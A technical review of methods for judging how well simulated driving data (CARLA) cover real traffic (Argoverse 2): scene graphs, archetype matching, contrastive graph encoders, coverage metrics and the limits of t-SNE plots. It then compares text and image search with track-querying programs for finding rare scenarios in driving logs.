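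Suppose car C drives behind car B, which drives behind car A. Discovery finds that C follows B, B follows A and C follows A. Pruning removes the relation between C and A because it is redundant. Each remaining pair has one edge for leading and one for following, so a queue of four vehicles has 6 edges instead of 12, and a queue of ten has 18 instead of 90. An archetype for a queue then only has to describe direct neighbours.

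An earlier framework, in *S3C Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage for Autonomous Vehicles*, also turns sensor inputs into scene graphs to measure how well a dataset covers critical scenarios.

### Matching archetypes

An archetype is a small graph that an engineer defines by hand for one traffic pattern. Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 of them, ten of which apply only at intersections. Three archetypes involve two vehicles, which follow each other, drive in neighbouring lanes or face each other. Nine involve three vehicles, four involve four vehicles and two involve five.

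The software decides whether a scene contains an archetype by looking for a subgraph isomorphism, which assigns every archetype node to a different road user in the scene so that the relations between the chosen road users are the same as in the archetype. Node attributes must also match if the engineer has included them in the check. The rest of the scene doesn't matter. For a four-vehicle archetype and a scene with 30 vehicles, there are 30 · 29 · 28 · 27 = 657,720 possible assignments. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The VF2 algorithm is fast enough for graphs of this size because it assigns one road user at a time and abandons an attempt as soon as a relation doesn't fit.

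A cut-in and a queue of three vehicles, both at an intersection, have the same number of vehicles and edges and the same types of relation. The lane-change attribute is presumably what distinguishes them.

The output is a table with one row per scene and one column per archetype. The researchers used it to find how often each archetype occurs in each dataset. The counts below follow from their percentages if every scene counts once.

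| Archetype | Argoverse 2 | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% (about 1,394) | 0.3% (about 6) |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% (about 1,547) | 2.6% (about 53) |
| Simple following | 31.8% (about 5,406) | 42.3% (about 867) |

In a cut-out, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle in front of it. At the rate found in the real data, about 168 of the simulated scenes would contain a cut-out at an intersection, but only six do. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and six scenes are too few to show how a driving system handles cut-outs at intersections.

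The opposite difference in simple following is harder to interpret. Mühlenstädt and Bause conclude that their simulation emphasises highway driving over complex urban intersections, yet they describe the six maps as urban. They count a two-vehicle archetype only when the two vehicles are isolated from other traffic. The share of simple following may therefore be higher in CARLA because a few dozen vehicles are spread thinly over a whole town, which leaves more of them in isolated pairs.

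The table also would not show a gap among road users that matched none of the defined archetypes. These made up 38% of road users across both datasets.

### Speeds and combinations

Two datasets can contain an archetype equally often and still differ in how fast its vehicles drive. The researchers therefore compared speeds separately for each role in a pattern, using their rule for holes with its limits of 0.5% and 15%. They found several holes in the pattern with a lead vehicle and a vehicle in the next lane. One was the neighbour driving at 12 to 15 m/s (43 to 54 km/h), an ordinary speed on a city's main roads. A lane-change function tested only in this simulated traffic would rarely encounter a neighbour at that speed.

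The rule's result depends on how finely engineers divide the speeds. Suppose 0.8% of the real vehicles and none of the simulated ones drive at 12 to 13 m/s, so that range counts as a hole. If engineers split it into two halves with 0.4% each, neither half reaches the 0.5% minimum, so neither counts as a hole, although the data are the same.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also compared how often pairs of archetypes occur in the same scene. They report that following and overtaking occur together in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. Merging occurs with a "3-Chain" in 12.7% of real scenes and 2.1% of simulated ones, and crossing occurs with a "4-Intersection" in 11.8% and 1.5%.

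These names don't match the list of 18 archetypes, which contains no overtaking, merging or crossing pattern, so readers can't trace the figures to a definition. If "4-Intersection" means the cut-out at an intersection, which appears in 8.2% of real scenes, a joint rate of 11.8% is impossible, because two patterns can't occur together more often than either occurs at all. But the name could refer to another four-vehicle pattern. As published, the co-occurrence figures are much weaker evidence than the counts for single archetypes.

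Even with clear names, a pair may be rare in the simulator only because one of its members is rare there. For example, any pair that includes the cut-out at an intersection can occur in at most 0.3% of the simulated scenes. Pairs are informative when both members are common in the simulator but rarely occur together there.

### An encoder that uses the edges

Somebody has to think of an archetype before software can count it. This limit, along with the cost of matching large collections, led the researchers to add embeddings. Their encoder is a graph isomorphism network with edge features, or GINE, a variant of the message passing that Zipfl and colleagues use. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes the main idea, which is to add the features of an edge to the state of the neighbour at its other end. The usual form of the update is

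vᵢ′ = MLP( (1 + ε) · vᵢ + Σⱼ ReLU( vⱼ + eⱼᵢ ) )

Again, v and e stand for node states and edge features. MLP is a small neural network, ε is a number that sets the weight of the node's own state, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because of the edge term, a car 10 m ahead in the same lane and an oncoming car 10 m away contribute different messages, even if they have the same speed.

The encoder has five such layers, so information can travel along up to five relations. It then calculates the mean, maximum and sum of all node states, joins the three results and compresses them into a 192-number embedding. The maximum can preserve a single extreme value, such as one very fast vehicle.

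### The temperature-scaled contrastive loss

In each training step, the software makes two altered views of 384 graphs, with noise on the speeds and path lengths and a 10% chance of deletion for every edge. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, call the loss for this kind of training the normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. For two views i and j of the same scene it is

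ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ],  k ≠ i

The function sim is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all other views in the batch. A batch of 384 scenes has 768 views, so each view has one partner and 766 negatives. The loss approaches zero when a view is much more similar to its partner than to any negative.

The temperature τ controls how much more weight similar negatives get than dissimilar ones. Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.8 to one scene and 0.2 to another. At τ = 1, the more similar scene supplies 65% of their combined weight in the sum, so training pushes both away with comparable force. At τ = 0.07, the value Mühlenstädt and Bause use, it supplies more than 99.9%. Training therefore concentrates on the scenes that are hardest to tell apart, whereas in the triplet loss of Zipfl and colleagues, most randomly chosen scenes soon had no effect.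 The low temperature also strengthens the unwanted push between near-identical scenes, such as two traffic jams.

The vectors z come from a projection head, a small network applied to the embedding. Chen and colleagues found that the embedding is a better representation than the head's output, so they discard the head after training. Engineers therefore measure distances between embeddings, which the loss affects only indirectly.

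Deleting edges may also make archetype gaps harder to find. A cut-out consists of four vehicles and six edges. If the software deletes edges independently, all six remain in only 0.9⁶ = 53% of views. The pattern is incomplete in the other 47%, but training still treats these views as the same scene, so the encoder learns to tolerate the loss of the relations that define an archetype.

### Coverage as a number

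With embeddings for both sets, engineers can calculate coverage as the share of reference scenes that have an assessed scene within a radius r:

C(r) = (1/|R|) · |{ x ∈ R : min d(f(x), f(a)) ≤ r over all a ∈ A }|

R is the reference set, A the assessed set, f the encoder and d the Euclidean distance. Mühlenstädt and Bause propose a version with a density threshold, which would first estimate how densely the Argoverse scenes fill each region of the embedding space and then check whether the regions above the threshold contain CARLA scenes. Swapping the two datasets would find simulated scenes that have no real counterpart.

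A made-up reference set of ten scenes illustrates the difference.

| Reference scenes | Distance to the nearest simulated scene | Other reference scenes within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five of following | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 | 4 each |
| Three cut-outs at an intersection | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 2 each |
| One left turn facing oncoming traffic | 0.30 | 0 |
| One truck reversing out of a driveway | 0.90 | 0 |

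With a radius of 0.4, the five car-following scenes and the left turn are covered, so C(0.4) = 6/10. Suppose the density version considers only scenes with at least two others within 0.3. The left turn and the truck drop out, and five of the remaining eight scenes are covered, leaving the three cut-outs as the only gap. The threshold filters out tracking errors and other oddities, but it also removes the reversing truck because that scene is isolated too. Such isolated scenes make up the long tail, and a larger reference set doesn't necessarily help, because the density threshold usually rises with it.

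A radius also needs some justification. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, study the related problem of choosing which images to label. They call a ball of radius δ around an example pure if everything inside it has the same label, and define purity as the probability that a ball is pure. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example, they prove that

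error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

With 90% coverage and 95% purity, the error is at most 15%. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity, so complete coverage with a huge radius gives no useful limit on the error. The rule is to use the largest radius at which at least 95% of balls are pure, with automatically formed clusters replacing the missing labels. For traffic, archetypes could provide the labels. An engineer would then choose the largest radius at which nearly all scenes within that distance of a cut-out also contain one.

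Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, avoid a fixed radius. Each reference example gets its own, equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. They also derive the coverage to expect when N reference and M assessed examples come from the same distribution:

E[coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1) · … · (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) · … · (M + N − k)]

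With two sets of equal size and k = 5, the expected coverage is about 97%. With 17,000 reference scenes and 2,050 assessed ones, it is 43%. Even a perfect simulator would appear to miss more than half of real traffic because the simulated set is smaller. Engineers could correct for this by drawing 2,050 Argoverse scenes at random, or by raising k to 27, which brings the expected coverage to 95%. A fixed radius has the same problem, but no equally simple formula gives the size of the error.

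A coverage measure that uses a radius records only whether a scene has a neighbour within that radius, so it discards the distance itself. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *The Fault in Our Metrics* by progressively distorting 5,000 photographs. The coverage measure of Naeem and colleagues stayed between 1.00 and 0.99, while the average distance from an original to the nearest distorted image rose from 31.4 to 35.0. They recommend reporting such distances directly. However, a rare gap can have little effect on the average. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 0.2 for 99% of reference scenes and at 1.0 for the other 1%, the average is 0.208. Sorting the reference scenes by distance, largest first, would put that 1% at the top.

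### Do the embeddings find the archetype gaps?

Mühlenstädt and Bause reasoned that if the embeddings contain the relevant information, they should reveal the archetype gaps without explicit matching. They presented loss curves, two-dimensional plots and pictures of scenes next to their nearest neighbours, but didn't measure how many of the gaps the embeddings reveal.

A falling loss shows that the encoder gets better at recognising altered copies of scenes. The nearest-neighbour pictures show whether scenes with similar embeddings look alike, and some usefully compare simulated with real scenes. But even a scene in the middle of a coverage gap has a nearest neighbour. The researchers also chose the scenes at random, and ten randomly chosen real scenes have a 42% chance of including no cut-out at an intersection.

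Engineers could run the missing test with little more than the data they already have. They could compare the coverage of the roughly 1,394 real scenes that contain a cut-out at an intersection with that of the other 15,606. If the embeddings capture the gap, coverage should be clearly lower for the cut-out scenes. The same comparison would work for each archetype that is rare in the simulator, with archetypes that are equally common in the simulated and real sets as controls.

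Embedding distances may not reveal a gap in the simulated data that archetype counts show clearly. Archetype matching checks whether a pattern occurs anywhere in a scene, while the distance between embeddings reflects the scene as a whole. In a scene with 40 road users, the four vehicles in a cut-out are a tenth of the total. The simulator may well have produced a scene with the same density and speeds but no cut-out, and the encoder could place the two close together.

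### What two-dimensional plots can hide

To plot the embeddings, the researchers reduced the 192 numbers per scene to two with principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE. PCA keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Scenes that differ only in other directions are plotted at the same point, so a real cut-out may appear on top of a simulated queue.

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. For each pair of scenes it calculates how likely scene j is to be a neighbour of scene i,

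p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),  k ≠ i

and then arranges points on a plane so that similar probabilities result. The number σᵢ adapts the width of the neighbourhood to each scene.

Adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change the result of this formula, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.8 have squares of 0.04 and 0.64. Adding 1 to both squares gives distances of about 1.02 and 1.28. The farther scene goes from four times as far away as the nearer one to only about a quarter farther, but the plot stays the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that for any clearly clustered dataset there is another with almost no separation and identical t-SNE plots. A t-SNE plot therefore can't show whether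 the simulated scenes lie within the coverage radius of the real ones.

Outliers are a worse problem for a gap search. The same researchers prove that t-SNE can't draw one point far from all the others, however far away it is in the original space. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. A real scene with no simulated counterpart could therefore appear in the middle of simulated scenes.

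Better settings can't remove these limits entirely. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar and have no meaningful equivalent on a plane. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in such plots need not correspond to the original space. However, earlier proofs show that t-SNE does display clusters that are well separated in the data. An island of Argoverse points without CARLA points is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for gaps, provided engineers then check the distances in all 192 dimensions. The absence of islands is only weak evidence that there are no gaps.

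### Differences that are not coverage gaps

The scenes in Argoverse 2 are not a random sample of city traffic. According to *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, Argo AI started from logs already tagged as interesting or hard to predict. Software then gave high scores to sharp turns, strong braking, lane changes, paths through intersections and dense traffic. A cut-out at an intersection meets several of these criteria, so its 8.2% share is probably higher than in ordinary driving, and some of the difference from CARLA comes from this selection. That many cut-outs may well be appropriate in a test set, but an engineer who adjusted the simulator to match Argoverse 2 and then used it to estimate how often a vehicle gets into trouble per kilometre would get a distorted answer.

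The two sources also measure traffic differently. The Argoverse recordings contain the typical errors of a real-time tracker and miss vehicles hidden behind others, while CARLA provides every vehicle's exact position. If car B disappears behind a truck, the graph may link car C directly to car A with a longer path between them. A position error near a lane line can falsely mark a lane change, so that a queue looks like a cut-in. These tracking errors and gaps may make some archetypes more frequent in the real data.

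Simulated vehicles also behave differently from real ones. Teglia et al. (2025), in *R3ST*, criticise CARLA's rule-based vehicle movement because it can't model unpredictable human decisions. *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025), which connects the simulator to recorded motorway traffic, makes a similar point about CARLA's built-in traffic control. Adding intersections wouldn't fix this deficiency in the simulated data, because the same rules would control the added vehicles.

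An encoder trained on both sources can learn all these differences, whether or not they matter for driving. Chen and colleagues found a similar shortcut with photographs. Two crops of the same picture usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about the content. They distorted the colours to prevent this. In a mixed batch of traffic graphs, a network could use the source in the same way. If the batches reflect the sizes of the two datasets, about 41 of the 384 graphs come from CARLA, so a network that recognises a graph as simulated can rule out about nine tenths of the wrong matches. Neither the added noise nor the deleted edges would reliably hide the source.

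Road user types may also reveal whether a scene is simulated or real. The script generates cars, trucks and motorcycles. If it generates no pedestrians or cyclists, the encoder can recognise every scene that includes one as real. That difference would also be a coverage gap, which archetypes made of vehicles can't show.

Experiments suggest that contrastive training doesn't remove such differences on its own. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained networks on two kinds of images together, such as photographs and sketches, and found that the features still varied substantially between the two. The features were still useful because information about the kind of image was largely separate from information about its content. It is an open question whether the same holds for traffic graphs.

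If it does, measured coverage can fall even when the traffic is the same, as the example with ten scenes shows. Suppose the simulator's peculiarities shift every simulated scene by 0.35 in a direction at right angles to all differences in traffic. A distance of 0.10 then becomes √(0.10² + 0.35²) = 0.36, and 0.90 becomes 0.97. With a radius of 0.25, coverage falls from five scenes out of ten to none. The order of the distances doesn't change, so the reversing truck and the cut-outs still top a sorted list. Ranking scenes by distance is therefore safer than counting those beyond a radius, as long as the shift is roughly the same for all scenes.

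Engineers can estimate the shift by comparing real scenes with each other. They would use 2,050 Argoverse scenes as the assessed set and calculate how well these cover the rest. If they covered 90% and the simulated scenes covered 20%, the 70-point difference would include both missing situations and the simulator's peculiarities. To separate the two, the engineers could look at real scenes of simple following, a situation the simulator produces often. If even these had no simulated neighbour within the radius, differences in measurement or driving behaviour would be a more likely cause than a missing kind of scene.

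## Searching driving logs by example or by description

Comparing two whole datasets, as Mühlenstädt and Bause did, reveals a missing situation only if the reference set contains it. Engineers often want to know instead whether the assessed set has enough examples of one particular situation, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the road. They describe the situation in words or provide an example image, and an encoder turns this query into an embedding. Software then returns the stored images or scenarios with the nearest embeddings, and the engineers count the true matches. If they find too few, they can run the same search on unlabelled logs and send the results for labelling.

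Current search methods are useful for collecting more data, which only requires finding some good examples. They are unreliable for establishing a coverage gap, because the search must then miss almost nothing.

### Waymo's Content Search

*Seeing is Knowing*, a 2020 Waymo blog post, describes Content Search, an early industrial tool of this kind. Before Content Search, Waymo's researchers filtered the logs by properties such as an object's estimated speed and height. To find people on scooters, they might have looked for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 mph, but many other objects fit that description.

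Content Search instead stores an embedding for every object in the logs, which in 2020 meant billions of objects from 20 million miles of driving. An engineer who wants more examples of cacti can submit a cactus from the logs, a photo from the internet or even a drawing, and get similar-looking objects within seconds. The tool also has a classifier for very narrow categories, such as makes of car or breeds of dog, and software that reads text on signs and vehicles.

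Because each object has its own embedding, a small object doesn't disappear among the road, buildings and sky around it. However, the search can return only objects that the perception software picked out. It also considers one object at a time, so it may miss a closed lane, which consists of ordinary cones in an unusual arrangement. Waymo credits the tool with faster labelling and better detection of people on electric scooters, for example, but the post gives no figures for how many of the relevant objects a search finds.

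### Images and text in one embedding space

Engineers need an example before they can search by example, and they may not have one if the situation is missing from the data. A joint image-text encoder lets them search with words instead. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, produce embeddings in the same space. The best-known such encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures.

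The training resembles the contrastive learning that Mühlenstädt and Bause used, except that it pairs a picture with its caption instead of pairing two altered views of a scene. The loss is small when each picture lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption lies much closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. After enough training, the embedding of the phrase "person in a wheelchair" is close to those of photographs that show one, although nobody has labelled wheelchairs.

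An embedding of a whole image preserves little information about where things are. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Semantic-Drive*, notes that such embeddings often fail to separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the lane, since both images contain the same things. Some models therefore produce a separate embedding for each small patch, and the search software ranks images by their best-matching patch.

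Engineers can compute the embeddings of all stored images in advance, so a search only has to embed the query and compare it with the stored ones. For a million images with 1,024 numbers each, the comparison still takes about a billion multiplications. A vector index avoids most of them. One common design divides the stored embeddings into, say, 1,000 cells and compares the query only with those in the ten cells whose centres are nearest, which is about 1% of the work. The search misses any true match outside those ten cells, even one just across a boundary.

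### A test with every image checked by hand

Measuring what a search misses requires knowing every correct result. Albarham and Berggren, in *Scalable Vision–Language Machine Learning for Semantic Retrieval of Autonomous Driving Logs*, searched 3,502 multi-camera driving videos and used another model's captions as the ground truth. This costs less than labeling by hand, but if the caption model misses a wheelchair, the search is not penalized for missing it too.

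For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, used human annotators instead. They combined 423,798 images from eleven public driving datasets, and annotators spent eight months searching every image for 90 rare classes, including sheep, firefighters, wheelchairs, boat trailers and temporarily invalid road markings. This took more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total. Reviewers checked each image at least twice, and the researchers required accuracy above 98%, which they verified on a random tenth of the images.

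SearchAD deliberately does not preselect unusual images. Preselection makes rare objects too common, and it can drop the same difficult images that a search would overlook. Each of the dataset's 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. The remaining 78,832 images form the test set.

Each class has a text query with up to three keywords and four descriptive sentences, and an image query with five example pictures. The software averages the embeddings of a query's parts and ranks all test images by their similarity to the average. The evaluation leaves out images in which the relevant object covers fewer than 50 pixels.

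Embacher and colleagues score the rankings with two measures. Let K be the number of true images for a class and r(k) the number of them among the first k results. R-precision is the share of the true images that appear in the first K results:

RP = r(K) / K

Average precision considers the whole ranking. At every rank k where a true image appears, it takes the share of true images so far, and then averages these shares:

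AP = (1/K) · Σ r(k)/k, summed over the ranks k of the true images

Suppose a class has four true images, at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 20. Two of them are among the first four results, so R-precision is 50%. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/20) / 4 = 59%. Both reach 100% only if all true images come first. Mean average precision and mean R-precision average these scores over all 90 classes. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, a competition in searching more than 600 driving videos with about 2,000 text queries, also uses R-precision as its main measure.

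### How well the searches did

The table shows the results for several models on the test set, with mean average precision first and mean R-precision in brackets.

| Model | Text query | Image query |
|---|---|---|
| NARADIO | 14.27% (17.91%) | 8.31% (10.61%) |
| BLIP2 | 9.14% (11.90%) | 7.95% (10.82%) |
| BLIP2 after fine-tuning | 12.06% (15.60%) | 11.13% (13.83%) |
| GroundingDINO | 5.25% (6.49%) | 7.62% (10.45%) |

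NARADIO, the best model without fine-tuning, accepts images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and keeps 4,096 patch embeddings for each. But on average, the first K results include less than a fifth of a class's true images.

Searching with words worked better than searching with pictures for most models. The researchers attribute this to the stronger link between text and meaning. A picture of a cow also contains a road, a fence and a sky, which may lead the search to the wrong scenes. Results from image queries depend on the choice of examples too. Replacing the five hand-picked pictures with random ones from the training set lowered BLIP2's mean average precision from 7.95% to 5.36%. An engineer who has only one or two poor examples of a rare situation should expect a similar or larger drop.

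Fine-tuning BLIP2 on SearchAD's training images and the text descriptions of the classes also improved its search by example, although the training made no special use of the example pictures. But the training and test sets contain the same 90 classes, so the gain doesn't show that fine-tuning helps with situations nobody has labelled. Fine-tuning would be most useful for a team that repeatedly searches for the same known rare classes.

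The researchers also embedded regions of each image separately, along with the whole image, using part of an object detector to propose regions that might contain something. This raised BLIP2's image search score from 7.95% to 12.46% but required many more embeddings.

Search speed limits which methods engineers can use. An index cut BLIP2's search of the test set from 5.55 seconds to 0.28 seconds and lowered its mean average precision by only 0.4%. GroundingDINO, an object detector that accepts text, has to process every image again for each new query, and searching the test set this way took more than 20 hours.

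### Small objects and related classes

Many of the failures occur because the objects are small. SearchAD has a category for loose items and street furniture, such as balls, traffic cones, suitcases and wheelbarrows. The median bounding box in this category is smaller than 28 by 28 pixels. BLIP2 accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so if the original is 1,920 pixels wide, an object 28 pixels wide shrinks to about three. BLIP2's text search reached a mean average precision of 13.51% for the largest third of all objects and 1.45% for the smallest third.

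A search that finds only large, close examples of a lost suitcase is a problem for finding coverage gaps, because the suitcase matters most to a driving system while it is still far away and small. Such a search could also fill a training set with close examples and leave out the distant ones.

Searches also mistakenly return objects from related classes. For the query "cow", all eight text-search methods returned at least one traffic sign with a picture of a cow among their first five results. A query for medical staff returned ambulances, and one for open bonnets returned cars with open boots and doors. A person can easily spot these errors, but they become dangerous when software counts the results automatically, because it could count the signs as cows and miss that the dataset has none.

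The best model also depends on the class. For fog, BLIP2 reached an average precision of 87.33% and NARADIO only 1.58%, although NARADIO is much better overall. NARADIO compares the query with individual patches, and the researchers found that local details could cause errors, such as when a dirty windscreen looked like fog. An engineer who chose NARADIO for its average score and searched for fog could easily conclude that the data contain little fog.

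A good first page of results can also be misleading. In a NARADIO search for open boots, 88% of the first 50 results were correct, but its average precision for this class on the test set was only 7.58%. The first results show that the search can find the right kind of image, but not how many matching images are ranked further down.

### Why an empty search doesn't prove absence

Since every query has nearest neighbours, a search is "empty" when engineers look through the first results and find no true match.

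Suppose a dataset contains 40 images of a rare class. At NARADIO's mean R-precision of 17.91%, about seven of them appear in the first 40 results. The other 33 rank lower, possibly by thousands of places. An engineer who stops at 40 results and reports seven examples underestimates the true number by a factor of almost six.

With fewer true images, the search may find none. If the dataset contains five and each has an independent 17.91% chance of appearing in the first five results, the chance that none appears is 0.8209⁵ = 37%. Suppose the engineer initially considered it equally likely that the dataset held five such images or none. After the empty search, the probability that it holds none is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73%, which is a reason to look further but not enough to conclude that the images are missing.

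The evidence is often weaker than it would be if misses were independent. An encoder that hardly recognises a class misses all its examples together, so looking through more results helps little. NARADIO's average precision for cats was 0.14%, which corresponds to roughly one true image in 700 results.

Engineers can estimate how many relevant images a search misses by adding known examples to the dataset being assessed. For instance, they could add 20 images of wheelchair users from another source and run the query. If 15 of the 20 appear in the first 500 results, the search finds about three quarters of such images at that depth. If the dataset already contained five such images, the chance of missing all five would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If only four of the added images appear, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The added images should resemble those the engineers are looking for in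 size, distance and camera type, since large, close examples would make the search look better than it is.

Running the same query on a reference set of equal size also helps. If the first 100 results contain 60 true matches in the reference set and three in the assessed set, the difference suggests that the assessed set has fewer such scenes, even if the search misses many matches in both. This assumes that the search misses a similar share in each set, which is doubtful if the sets come from different cameras or countries. Differences between simulated and recorded traffic can similarly distort distances between embeddings.

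Slower methods miss less. Guillen-Perez built a system in which an object detector lists what it finds in an image, several vision-language models examine the image and the list, and another language model reconciles their answers. On 108 difficult images from nuScenes, the system recognised 96.6% of the categories that a person marked, while CLIP recognised 47.5%. Its precision was only slightly higher than CLIP's (71% against 68%). The test was small and measured tagging rather than ranking. The system needs about a minute per image on one graphics card, so processing SearchAD's test set would take about 55 days. Engineers could use it to check a few thousand candidates from a faster search, but it would not recover images that the faster search had dropped.

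### Searching for movement

Yao, Garg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* that image-text search and keyword search often miss events such as cut-ins and hard braking, since the text may not describe the relevant movement. *ContextMotionCLIP* combines body-model motion and video frames in an embedding space shared with text, so engineers can search for unusual pedestrian behaviour.

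*Multimodal Scenario Similarity Search for Autonomous Driving* (Matuszka, Tamásy and Szolár, 2026) compares two vision-based methods of finding similar driving scenarios with two that use only trajectories. One trajectory method directly matches the paths of surrounding road users, and the other, ScenarioFormer, is an encoder trained on trajectories by contrastive learning. On scenarios that people had marked as similar or dissimilar, the trajectory methods did well for cut-ins, turns and queues, and the vision methods did best where appearance was informative. Combining both types consistently gave better results than using either alone.

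The result suggests that similarity is ambiguous. A cut-in on a snowy motorway and one on a sunny motorway involve similar movement but look different. An engineer who asks whether a dataset covers cut-ins in snow therefore needs both kinds of similarity. A single combined score can still rank a sunny cut-in above a snowy one, but checking for the cut-in and the snow separately would avoid this.

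Trajectories have no captions, so searching them with words takes another step. In *Large Language Model-Informed Geometric Trajectory Embedding for Driving Scenario Retrieval*, Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write descriptions of 15-second segments from highD, a public set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways.

They first trained an autoencoder on the trajectories, with the Hausdorff distance as the reconstruction error. For two trajectories A and B, this distance is

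d_H(A, B) = max( maxₐ min_b d(a, b), max_b minₐ d(a, b) )

The Hausdorff distance finds, for every point of each trajectory, the nearest point of the other, and keeps the largest of these distances. The more usual mean squared error averages over all points, so short manoeuvres have little effect on it. Suppose a car drives straight for 90 of 100 points and spends the other ten in the next lane, 3.5 m away. Compared with a car that stays in its lane, its mean squared error is 10 · 3.5² / 100 ≈ 1.2 m². A car that drives 1.1 m off-centre the whole time has about the same error. The Hausdorff distance is 3.5 m in the first case and 1.1 m in the second, so it distinguishes the lane change from the off-centre driving. HDBSCAN found 49 clusters in the embeddings from the version that used the Hausdorff distance and eight in those from the version that used mean squared error. But the Hausdorff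 distance ignores the order of the points, so it is less suited to detecting differences in timing.

The language model GPT-4o then described every scenario in three steps: on its own, compared with its five nearest neighbours in the cluster, and compared with random scenarios from the other clusters. Software stored the descriptions in a graph of linked facts, which a language model searches to answer questions.

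The researchers tested 33 queries at three levels of detail and measured precision at five, the share of the first five results that were correct. Precision was 98% for simple queries (such as a vehicle keeping a constant speed), 80.2% for more specific ones (such as a pass from the left), and 62.4% for the most specific (such as swerving right at high speed). The average over all levels was also 80.2%.

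These percentages are much higher than SearchAD's, but the two aren't comparable because these don't measure the share of matching scenes that the search missed. If the data contain 1,000 lane changes and the search returns five correct ones, precision at five is 100%, although the search has found only 0.5% of them. Sohn and colleagues say that measuring the missed share would require fully labeled datasets.

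In their test, the system reported false gaps, answering that the dataset contained few or no examples of stop-and-go traffic and long overtaking manoeuvres. The researchers suspect that the manoeuvres were longer than the 15-second segments, so no single segment showed one completely. The written answers can also contradict each other. One has vehicle 273 moving from lane 1 to lane 2, and another has it moving from lane 2 to lane 0 at the same moment, so the answers need to be checked against the trajectories.

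### Programs that query object tracks

A language model can also translate the description into a program that checks recorded tracks, which give the positions, sizes and types of all detected road users over time. This method doesn't match scenes by the distance between embeddings. The best-known version is RefAV, from the team behind Argoverse 2. According to *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026), the language model receives the description and a list of 28 ready-made functions, which check, for example, whether a vehicle is turning or has something in front of it. It combines these functions into a Python script that runs over all tracks.

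To find "a truck cuts in closely ahead of the test car", a script could select all trucks, keep the moments when one changes lanes, and then keep only the lane changes that put the truck less than 15 m ahead of the test car. The script returns the truck's identity and the start and end times of the event. Engineers can read the script and change the 15 m threshold if they disagree with it, whereas an embedding has no such threshold to adjust.

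The Argoverse 2 scenario mining challenge tests such systems with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 recordings of about 15 seconds each. Its main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100. It combines how well a system picks out the right road users and how well it tracks each one, counting only the time when the described situation occurs. In 2026 the winning team scored 38.50. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-placed system, which scored 36.38.

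That system came first in a simpler task, deciding whether the described situation is happening at each moment. Its balanced accuracy was 77.21%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant moments recognised and the share of irrelevant moments rejected. A system that recognised 60% of the relevant moments and rejected 94% of the others would score about the same, so this method can also miss a large share of what engineers are looking for.

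Scripts fail for different reasons than embeddings. Cao and colleagues list scripts with thresholds so strict that they return nothing, scripts that select the wrong type of road user, and scripts that reverse a relation, such as who is in front of whom. Their system therefore runs each script on real recordings, summarises the results and lets the language model correct the script. This raised HOTA-Temporal on the validation data from 31.46 to 33.96. An empty result from an uncorrected script may come from a programming error, which is easier to find than a weakness in an encoder.

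Tracks also lack most of what a camera shows, such as the colour of a traffic light, a wet road or a load on a roof. Cao and colleagues added functions that ask a vision-language model about such details, and made the existing functions less sensitive to tracking errors. Together, these changes raised the score from 24.04 to 31.46, the largest gain in their tests. Chen and Greer instead run a CLIP search before the program. The search compares the description with short windows of video and gives the program only the tracks from the five best-matching windows of each recording. This raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.17 to 48.30, and two further additions raised it to 53.12.

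The scores from the two papers aren't comparable. With the same language model and the same source of tracks, a basic script-writing system scored 40.17 in Chen and Greer's tests and 21.32 in Cao and colleagues' tests, so the set-up or the scoring must differ. In both papers, adding images to tracks improves the result, which fits what Matuszka and colleagues found for embeddings.

| | Embedding search | Programs over tracks |
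|---|---|---|
| Finds better | Fog, snow, unusual vehicles and other things with a distinctive look | Cut-ins, speeds, distances and the order of events |
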